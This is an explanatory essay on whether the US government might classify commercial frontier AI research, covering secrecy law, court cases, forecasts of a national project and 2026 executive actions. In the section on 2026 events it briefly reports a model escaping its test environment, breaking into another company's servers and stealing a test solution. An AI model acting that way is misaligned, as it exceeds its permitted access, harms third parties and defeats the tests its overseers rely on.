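# When Governments Would Restrict Commercial AI Development Through Classification

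## What classification is and when it can reach private AI work

Classification is a legal status that makes information a state secret. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is a government's finding that it can trust them with secrets, and work that requires the information (the "need to know"). Governments mostly classify their own material, such as war plans, intelligence reports and weapon designs. Private companies, however, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and sell access to them. Most of the leading companies are American. People disagree about whether governments will extend classification to this commercial work. Some expect it once the models become dangerous or valuable enough. Others expect governments to rely on lighter controls, such as export licences, testing before release and security rules. Still others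 think secrecy on this scale would do more harm than good.

If a company's AI work were classified, most of its foreign engineers would lose access to it, because US agencies give clearances almost exclusively to citizens. So would any American who failed the background check or was still waiting for it. The remaining staff could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for the same project. Researchers could not publish the work or present it at a conference. The company could sell a classified product only to government-approved customers, and its own directors and investors might not be allowed to know what the product was. AI companies now rent space in commercial data centres and answer requests from all over the world. Classified work would instead have to run on computers in guarded buildings that met government standards, on networks cut off from the public internet.

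### What exactly would be secret

How much of this would happen depends on what the government chose to protect. It might classify a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so protecting them is the obvious way to guard against proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. A company could in principle keep selling a model's answers while its weights were secret, because customers never receive the weights. But every machine that served those customers would hold a state secret, and the company would have to secure all its data centres accordingly.

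Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. These are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and an engineer can memorize one. Even a short one can be very valuable. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a history of US secrecy rules, describes how American physicists in 1940 withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

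A government could also classify only the results of tests on a model. The United States has begun to do this. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model whose abilities pass the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can still sell the model, but it may not learn everything the government knows about it, because officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

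Finally, a government could classify the mere fact that a capability exists. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its purpose from nearly everyone, including high officials, until the bombing of Hiroshima. A company that depends on announcing new models could hardly operate under such a rule, though it could keep quiet for a while about a model it used only internally.

Several other government powers can resemble classification. An export control requires a licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals, even if the technology is not secret. Under licensing, a regulator must approve a product before its maker may release it. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, two researchers who work on AI risk, call this approval regulation and model it on aircraft certification and drug approval, which people can read about without a security clearance.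 Nationalisation changes who owns a company, but a state-owned laboratory could still publish everything it did. Classification leaves ownership unchanged, as it does at arms manufacturers owned by shareholders. A government might combine these powers, but evidence that it will use one is only weak evidence that it will use another.

### Information the government owns or controls

Most American classification rests on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government. It must fall under one of eight listed subjects. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe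 that damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

AI would easily fit the order's list of subjects, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". The condition about ownership keeps commercial research out. A company that trains a model with its own money and staff has produced something the government neither owns nor controls, however dangerous it may be. The order's penalties likewise apply only to federal employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so they don't cover an engineer at a company with no such tie.

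"Control" probably does not include the mere power to regulate. With the right law, the government could regulate almost anything, so on that reading the condition would exclude almost nothing, and it is hard to see why anyone would have written it. The order's list of definitions does not include the word, however, and a lawyer for an ambitious administration might use that omission to argue for a broad reading.

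The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific information that is "not clearly related to the national security". That protects a paper on why neural networks learn, but gives much less protection to a paper on automated hacking. It is less clear how the rule applies to a method that makes every model more capable, including both chatbots and cyberweapons. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, and they must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. When they do classify information, they must set an end date, normally within 25 years.

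Executive Order 13526 was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal body that supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures that August, and its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) treats the order as the source of the current rules. A president could replace the order at any time, as Obama replaced a 1995 order, and the new version could drop the ownership condition. But the president would still need some authority from Congress to bind people who never agreed to keep the government's secrets.

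### Work done under contract

A company can bring its own work under the order by doing it for the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. As the order is worded, the documents officials feed into a model on those networks and much of its output become secret under such an agreement, but the copy of the model that the public uses does not.

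If an agency trains a commercial model further on secret documents, the retrained copy would plausibly be secret, but the original would not. The order requires anyone who generates classified information "in new form" to carry the original markings over to the new material, and weights that can reproduce the substance of a secret report would plausibly count as a new form. If an agency paid for an entire training run, the whole model would be produced for the government, and officials could classify all of it.

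When a contractor's staff create something they believe needs classification, the contractor must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The company's own staff therefore make the first judgment about what looks dangerous.

All this depends on the company's consent, since it can decline the contract. An administration might try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel a contract and then classify the result. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. But Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for the government, and that a power to obtain things does not include a power to stop others from having them. They concede that this argument is not conclusive. President Biden's 2023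 order on AI relied partly on the same Act, and nobody had challenged the order in court by the time his successor revoked it.

### Nuclear information, secret from birth

One body of American law makes private knowledge secret without any contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified.

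Restricted Data differs from information classified under Executive Order 13526 in two ways. It is "born secret," or classified from the moment it exists without a government decision, and it is classified no matter who produced it. Quist points out that a person without a clearance could work out something about nuclear weapons alone and then have no right to possess their own notes.

The government has softened this a little in practice. Since 1998, Energy Department regulations have required the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. The requirement is in tension with the statute, under which no decision is necessary, and Quist notes a similar tension elsewhere in the same regulations.

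The Act applies to an AI model only if the model contains or produces nuclear information. It does not cover a better training method or a model's ability to break into a power company's network. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, distinguish models whose weights anyone can download from models that stay on a company's servers. If downloadable weights contain nuclear secrets that users can retrieve, the weights may be born secret, or at least the part of them that holds the secrets. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells people, so perhaps only the outputs that reveal nuclear secrets would be Restricted Data.

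A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had assembled its answer from public sources. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public material, and according to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. Criminal penalties do require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. But AI companies regularly publish warnings that their models may soon help people make nuclear and other weapons, and Zhang and Henderson think a prosecutor could use those warnings to show that the companies had such reason.

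They think a court would likely hold a developer liable for nuclear information synthesised from public sources. That seems too confident, because it rests mainly on a preliminary ruling by one trial court in 1979, in a case the government later dropped. A developer could also avoid liability fairly easily by keeping weapons data out of the model or its answers, and the rest of its business would continue. The Act as it stands could be used to take particular models off the market, but it gives no one the power to classify AI research in general.

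Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as the obvious precedent if Congress ever wanted AI research to be secret wherever it was done. Anyone drafting such a law would face a problem that Congress met in 1945. The first version of the atomic energy bill left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information, but the line between the two proved so hard to draw that the final Act controlled nearly everything. The line is even harder to draw in AI, because the method that improves a weapon is very often the same method that improves a tutoring program.

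### Inventions in patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also reaches private work, through the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Someone who wants a patent must describe the invention, and the office normally publishes the description. If the head of an interested agency believes publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO. The order bars disclosure of the invention, and the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order lasts. Each order runs for one year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), but agencies can renew it, and they renew most orders year after year.

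The following figures come from *Invention Secrecy Activity*, in which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington, collects the patent office's counts. A "John Doe" order is one imposed on a private inventor.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
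| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in fiscal 2024, but none of the 356 applied to a private inventor, so the increase is not evidence that the government wanted more private technology. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of them. FAS (2016) reported that most secrecy orders cover inventions the government helped to develop. Orders count as private when the government has no property interest in the invention, and FAS counted 39 of these in fiscal 2017. The available numbers for fiscal 2025 are less reliable. In a video called *Your patent sucks*, a speaker on patent law put the total in effect at 6,543 and the new orders on private inventors at 18. If those numbers are right, the absence of new private orders in 2024 was temporary.

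Some of these orders may already concern AI. The government has not released the criteria that agencies use, so the public does not know the real scope of invention secrecy, as FAS (2018) observed. The Act's more basic weakness is that it applies when someone seeks a patent, and frontier developers that keep their best training methods as trade secrets have no reason to seek one. Patent examiners are therefore least likely to see the methods a government would most want to protect.

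### The constitutional limit

If Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act for AI, companies or researchers could still challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts presume that prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional, and the government has to persuade them otherwise.

The leading case concerned the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the *New York Times* began to publish in 1971. Classification did not by itself stop the newspaper. The government had to ask the courts for an order, and the Supreme Court refused it. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, under which the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Classifying a company's AI research would likewise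 not be enough to stop a researcher outside government service from publishing it. Officials would have to go before a judge and meet something like that test.

The government has met this standard once with nuclear information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal trial judge in Wisconsin agreed and blocked publication. After a newspaper printed much the same information, the government dropped the case and the injunction lapsed. No higher court ever ruled on whether information can be born secret.

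In the 1990s case *Bernstein v. Department of State*, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. He wanted to publish it both as a paper and as source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. The trial court held that the code was speech. As Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision, it did not extend that protection to object code, the translated version that only a machine reads. The dispute ended before the Supreme Court could take it up, so the case binds no other court.

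Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that training algorithms are probably protected speech, because people write them as text in programming languages that other people read, and discuss them much as they would any other idea. Weights are probably not protected, because they work as instructions to a machine, much as object code does, and engineers don't use them to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher admit that commercial research may get weaker protection than academic research, since Bernstein's standing as a scholar counted in his favour.

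A government could restrict weights with the least constitutional trouble, but a licensing scheme could cover them too, which weakens the case for classifying them. Mark and Scher think such a scheme would probably survive in court if it had clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Only secrecy can really contain research, but restricting research would bring the rule against prior restraint fully into play. With the hydrogen bomb, officials could point to a weapon whose effects everyone had seen. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had produced no comparable demonstration of destruction, and that courts might not accept forecasts in its place. They regard classifying AI research as sound policy, so they are not describing these obstacles to argue against it.

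Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to act first. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Control of an industry that drew more than $100 billion of private investment in a single year would surely count as important. On this reading, no existing statute lets an agency classify AI research in general. The conclusion is persuasive for a permanent regime in peacetime but less so for an emergency, when judges have often given presidents more room. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might cover dangerous AI.

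The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may treat privately generated information as secret from birth, or whether software or model weights are speech. It is also unclear how a judge would apply the Pentagon Papers test to a harm that experts disagree about. These questions may stay open for a long time, because courts can apply these limits only when somebody refuses to comply, and very few have. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies doing private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium stopped when officials asked them to. Quist found only one private party, *The Progressive*, that the government ever had to sue over Restricted Data. An AI company with Pentagon contracts to protect would also have strong reasons to comply, and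 then no court would hear the case.

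## The view that governments will classify frontier AI

People who expect governments to classify frontier AI rarely dwell on these legal obstacles. They expect a scare big enough that Congress will pass whatever law officials ask for and companies will cooperate more or less willingly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since started an AI hedge fund, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028.

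### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, starts from military power. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by about 2030. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Governments dealt with nuclear weapons before civilian uses of nuclear technology, and he expects the same order with AI.

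He then argues that a private company probably couldn't stop China's Ministry of State Security from stealing a model's weights if that became the ministry's top priority. The company would need help from American intelligence agencies. As a condition of that help, the government would vet researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. They would work in a SCIF, a room that meets government standards for classified work, and the state would guard the data centres. Aschenbrenner writes more about a government project than about classification, but his forecast includes both, since SCIFs are for classified work.

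He thinks security alone would make the project necessary, but he also gives other reasons. A chief executive who commanded a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and long-established checks limit what officials can do with a weapon. Companies in a commercial race might rush past safety problems, and ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week. He calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let "a random SF startup" build superintelligence.

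Aschenbrenner expects officials to understand this late and then move very fast. In February 2020 few American leaders took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects opinion on AI to shift as scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is near, and as someone demonstrates a frightening capability, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies could also shift opinion.

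He predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that a few hundred leading researchers will move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. He doesn't think the government needs to seize the companies. He compares their future position to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and thinks they will merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). This would avoid most of the legal trouble, because officials can already classify what a contractor produces for them. Civilian uses would return once the danger had passed, much as Boeing turned its work on military bombers into the 707 airliner.

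Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction that the project will come whether or not it is a good idea, but much of the chapter explains why the government should step in. A company's inability to protect superintelligence is a good reason for officials to act, but they will do so only if they notice the problem and find no easier solution. The Covid comparison supports his prediction less than it seems to, because people were already dying by March 2020.

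### The forecast and the events of 2026

A frightening demonstration came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reports that about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that the model wrote working attacks on its own. In June, President Trump signed the order that set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. *AI wars*, a July column in the *Hindustan Times*, described how an OpenAI model still in development had escaped its test environment, broken into another company's servers and stolen the solution to a test problem.

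The government became more involved over the summer. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026), the White House was working with developers on such measures, and lawmakers were attacking its strategy as ad hoc.

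The mood changed about when Aschenbrenner said it would, but the response was much milder than he predicted. Under the June order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other partners, down from 90 days in an earlier proposal, and the review is voluntary. In December 2026 the leading developers were still rival companies selling to the public. His central forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not yet come true but still could. He also wrote, in a passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but this prediction is harder to check because a competent theft might leave no public trace.

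By the end of 2026, officials had also heard such warnings for two and a half years without classifying frontier research across the industry. If the danger were as plain as Aschenbrenner thinks, one might expect them to have acted already. People who share his view can reply that officials act when somebody demonstrates a capability, not in response to warnings. The events of 2026 fit that pattern fairly well. Essays and reports had little visible effect, but the White House set up classified testing about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Two and a half years is also not very long, since more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full atomic effort.

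The reply is partly reasonable, but Mythos was a demonstration, and it led to voluntary reviews. Anyone who thinks the next demonstration will lead to classification should say how much worse it would have to be. Otherwise, no event could count against the view. The atomic precedent doesn't quite fit either. The government committed itself in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war, based on calculations. Nobody had yet built a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

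### Plans for a government project

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, worked out how such a project might operate. They drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. If a single department oversaw the project, they think it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has expertise in supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the energy and security experts they consulted doubted that the government could run the research day to day, so the AI companies would do that while officials oversaw security, the control of the models and the chain of command.

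The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris think the project would need significantly more each year. They propose that private investors keep funding more capable models in return for the profits from any model the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

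They put security ahead of speed. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. Until then, they argue, faster research would help China at least as much as the United States. They want new data centres far from cities, close vetting of staff, and a counterintelligence team that also disrupts rival countries' projects.

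Some of these details fit awkwardly with classification. Harris and Harris concede that nobody could hide the project, because it would use so much electricity. They also think the official clearance process takes too long, and that good private firms could check people's backgrounds better and much faster. But a private check would not give anyone a clearance, so either the government would have to speed up clearances, or much of the project would remain legally unclassified, though tightly secured.

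They also note that Congress might pay for the whole project, but probably only after AI had shown abilities so similar to those of a weapon of mass destruction that it was too late to build the project securely. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on demonstrated capability to trigger classification, because the secrets may already have leaked by the time officials are persuaded.

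The most official call for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The Commission asked Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. Martina and Tong (2024) observed in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy.

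The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy either. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and he cited the Apollo programme, which was carried out in full public view, alongside the Manhattan Project. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, also invoked the Manhattan Project when it proposed AGI "moonshot" programmes in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The press has even applied the comparison to the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for scientific research. Half of that programme's $1 billion budget comes from Japan, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Such analogies are also a poor guide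 to how much secrecy people want, because most people who use them seem to be asking for money and urgency.

### Secrecy as a safety measure

Some people would classify dangerous research even if the United States were not racing anyone, because they worry about misuse. A better training method works for whoever learns it, and nobody can recall it after publication. If the method lets a small group train a model that can design a pathogen, rules about what companies may sell will not help much. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against, so defenders can't count on catching up. It would follow that only people the state has vetted should learn the most dangerous methods. Scher and Alex Mark have since endorsed classifying AI research.

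Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. They compared several possible futures and rated the risk of misuse as high if governments keep leaving companies mostly alone, and low under a single American project. But they rated that project as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI, and locking the world into something like a permanent dictatorship. They would prefer an international halt to frontier development. Even under a halt, they see a need to protect algorithmic secrets, because governments would probably enforce it by watching large collections of chips, and better methods would let people do the same training with fewer chips.

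This argument would still hold in some cases where Aschenbrenner's would fail. Even if China already had every American method, Washington and Beijing might both want to keep those methods from terrorists. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because there is little sign that officials have accepted it. The June 2026 order measures hacking ability and does not restrict any training method.

### What people in the industry expect

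Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", and that he had thought so for a long time. But Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* also quotes him as saying that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and as stressing close partnership between governments and AI companies. A few days before his comments, the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. During the same session as Altman's comments, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said that the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the department an AGI if it built one.

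Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned more bluntly that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk called this a good point, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The technology journalist Kevin Roose feared that the quarrel with Anthropic was a rehearsal for nationalisation.

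All of these remarks concern who should own or command the companies, not whether their work should be secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also been privately pitching a government ownership stake to officials. A separate Fortune (2026) article described talks in which companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns might go to American households as dividends. Classification would reduce the sales on which those dividends depend. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership so that AI serves democratic values instead of profit, but the public would find it hard to check whether it did if the work were secret.

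More direct support comes from Harris and Harris, who report that many of their contacts in the leading labs have come to see AI as primarily a national security technology. Aschenbrenner reports that most of his San Francisco friends found a government project obvious once they considered it. But these are the impressions of people who already held the view, and neither their contacts nor his friends are a fair sample of the industry.

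### How much would become secret

In the mildest version, the companies stay separate and do classified work under contract, as aircraft manufacturers do. The Commission's proposal could easily turn into this. This version is also the most likely, because existing law covers it and several companies already supply AI for classified networks.

A single merged project would go much further. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines one under direct government control, without predicting or recommending it. She suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she accepts that lawyers dispute this. Commercial frontier development would then stop even if no law banned it. Her design includes a board with legal power to block new training, an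 anonymous channel for staff dissent, and whistleblower protections. A secret project would need these safeguards because outside researchers and journalists could no longer examine it.

A government could also classify only algorithmic secrets and let companies keep selling access to their models. This would be enough for people who mainly worry about dangerous methods spreading.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national security track built on different data. That would mean more secret AI, but it would not necessarily restrict commercial AI. The *Hindustan Times* column is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It suggests that Washington may insist on a monopoly over the strongest capabilities, while weaker models continue to change the everyday economy.

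### What the view depends on

Secrecy has to provide a useful lead or at least a useful delay. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's best available model on many tests. Grogan puts its reported training cost at under $6 million and notes that public technical reports describe the methods behind it. Classifying OpenAI's work would not have stopped DeepSeek from making its own discoveries. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that the leading developers have stopped publishing their best methods and that the cost of computing will leave only two or three serious competitors. His argument also requires a lead of only months, which secrecy might plausibly provide. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while Anthropic was restricting access to the model, although Anthropic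 did not need classification to restrict it.

The state also has to be better than companies at guarding secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. This is good evidence for government help, but that help need not include classification. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with today's components could bring compromised Chinese hardware into its data centres, and that replacing those suppliers would take years.

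Finally, rivals such as China must not already have the same methods, or classification would hide nothing from them. Grogan thinks open models, whose weights anyone can download, have already reached frontier performance. That overstates their ability at hacking, the skill that most alarmed Washington in 2026. When Trump signed the June order, the cheap open models were still below the level that concerned officials, according to R&D World. But China may not need to match the best American models to gain an advantage, and classifying American research would not stop it from using open ones. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese manufacturers put AI to work with less computing power and collect valuable industrial data as they do so.

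## The view that governments will rely on lighter controls

Many people expect the US government to control AI companies more tightly without classifying their research. They argue that commercial AI brings in investment and tax revenue and gives a country a lead over its rivals, largely because companies can hire and sell widely. Classification would end much of that. On this view, officials will add controls one at a time, each about as strong as the latest worry seems to require, and will classify only a narrow core, such as the tests that measure how useful a model would be to an attacker.

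### From visibility to ownership

Some researchers call this process soft nationalisation, because the government gains more and more say over private companies without buying or seizing them. It might demand reports on large training runs, station officials inside a company, vet its customers or insist on approving its senior managers. People who use the term think Aschenbrenner's single government project is unlikely. The leading AI teams are closely tied to some of the world's largest corporations, whose shareholders would fight a takeover, and most American policymakers credit competition for the country's lead. Officials could also satisfy nearly every security concern by combining milder measures, so they would take over a company only as a last resort.

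The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the process into stages. The government first seeks visibility, using reports, tests and notices of incidents to learn what companies are building. In the next stage, conditional permission, officials get a say over who may use a model and when. During operational integration, companies develop some models in classified programmes and secure facilities, and the state gives them priority for chips and power. Hard nationalisation follows only if all this fails or a crisis strikes. The article lists four things that could speed the process: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a leap in ability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

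These accounts suggest a rough ranking of measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What the government gains | What becomes secret |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Companies' word that they will check their own models | Nothing |
| Reporting and testing | Knowledge of what a model can do | Possibly the tests and their results |
| Requests to delay or limit a release | A say over the first customers, if the company agrees | Possibly the government's reasons |
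| Export licences | Legal power to keep a technology from foreigners | Nothing |
| Release licences | Legal power to keep a model from everyone | Possibly some of what companies submit |
| Classified programmes | Models that cleared staff build or adapt for the state | That work |
| Classification of commercial research | Control over who may know a method | Methods, weights or both |
| State ownership | Command of the whole company | Whatever the government chooses |

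Some classification appears on this list well before state ownership. The Cairo Review expects the leading developers to end up much like arms manufacturers, privately owned but with security clearances and classified work. People who predict classification expect at least that much. The two camps disagree about whether governments will also classify the work companies do for everyone else. Soft nationalisation is a loose forecast, since almost any new control seems to confirm it, but its prediction that ordinary commercial research will stay unclassified could turn out to be wrong.

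### Executive Order 14409

The United States tried several of these measures in 2026, beginning with testing. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives on 21 May. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the event was called off hours beforehand because a top adviser and some of the executives disliked the text. Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs, but both the May draft and the final order rule that out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

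Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmark for hacking and a framework for the voluntary reviews. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.

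The public may wait longer than the 30-day review, because under the text the White House published, the model then goes to "other trusted partners", whom officials help choose. These partners get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, so the cut from 90 days to 30 gave them most of what they wanted.

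The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for a new model. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the scheme, though voluntary in form, still creates substantial institutions, including secret benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A later administration could make the existing scheme compulsory instead of designing a new one.

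Within about a week of the signing, officials also limited public access to findings from the government's existing tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and had published some of its findings. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI, whose products CAISI tests, wanted the government to give the center more resources and responsibility. Some officials saw the halt in publication as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, so it may have resulted as much from a dispute over authority as from a deliberate policy of secrecy.

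The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House then refused to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while everyone else has had to rely on press reports. Critics object to secret testing on several grounds. A columnist at Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that officials hadn't worked out enough to have anything worth hiding.

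Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes terms under which a model would be kept in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access for the developer's own employees. These precautions are much like those governments take with classified material. As far as the reports go, nobody needs a clearance under these terms, and the limits apply during the review. Still, a company that built such an environment for every new model would have done part of the work that classification requires.

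### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading developer, that it needed a licence. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the letter arrived on 12 June and covered Mythos 5, the company's most capable model, and Fable 5, a version for the general public. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

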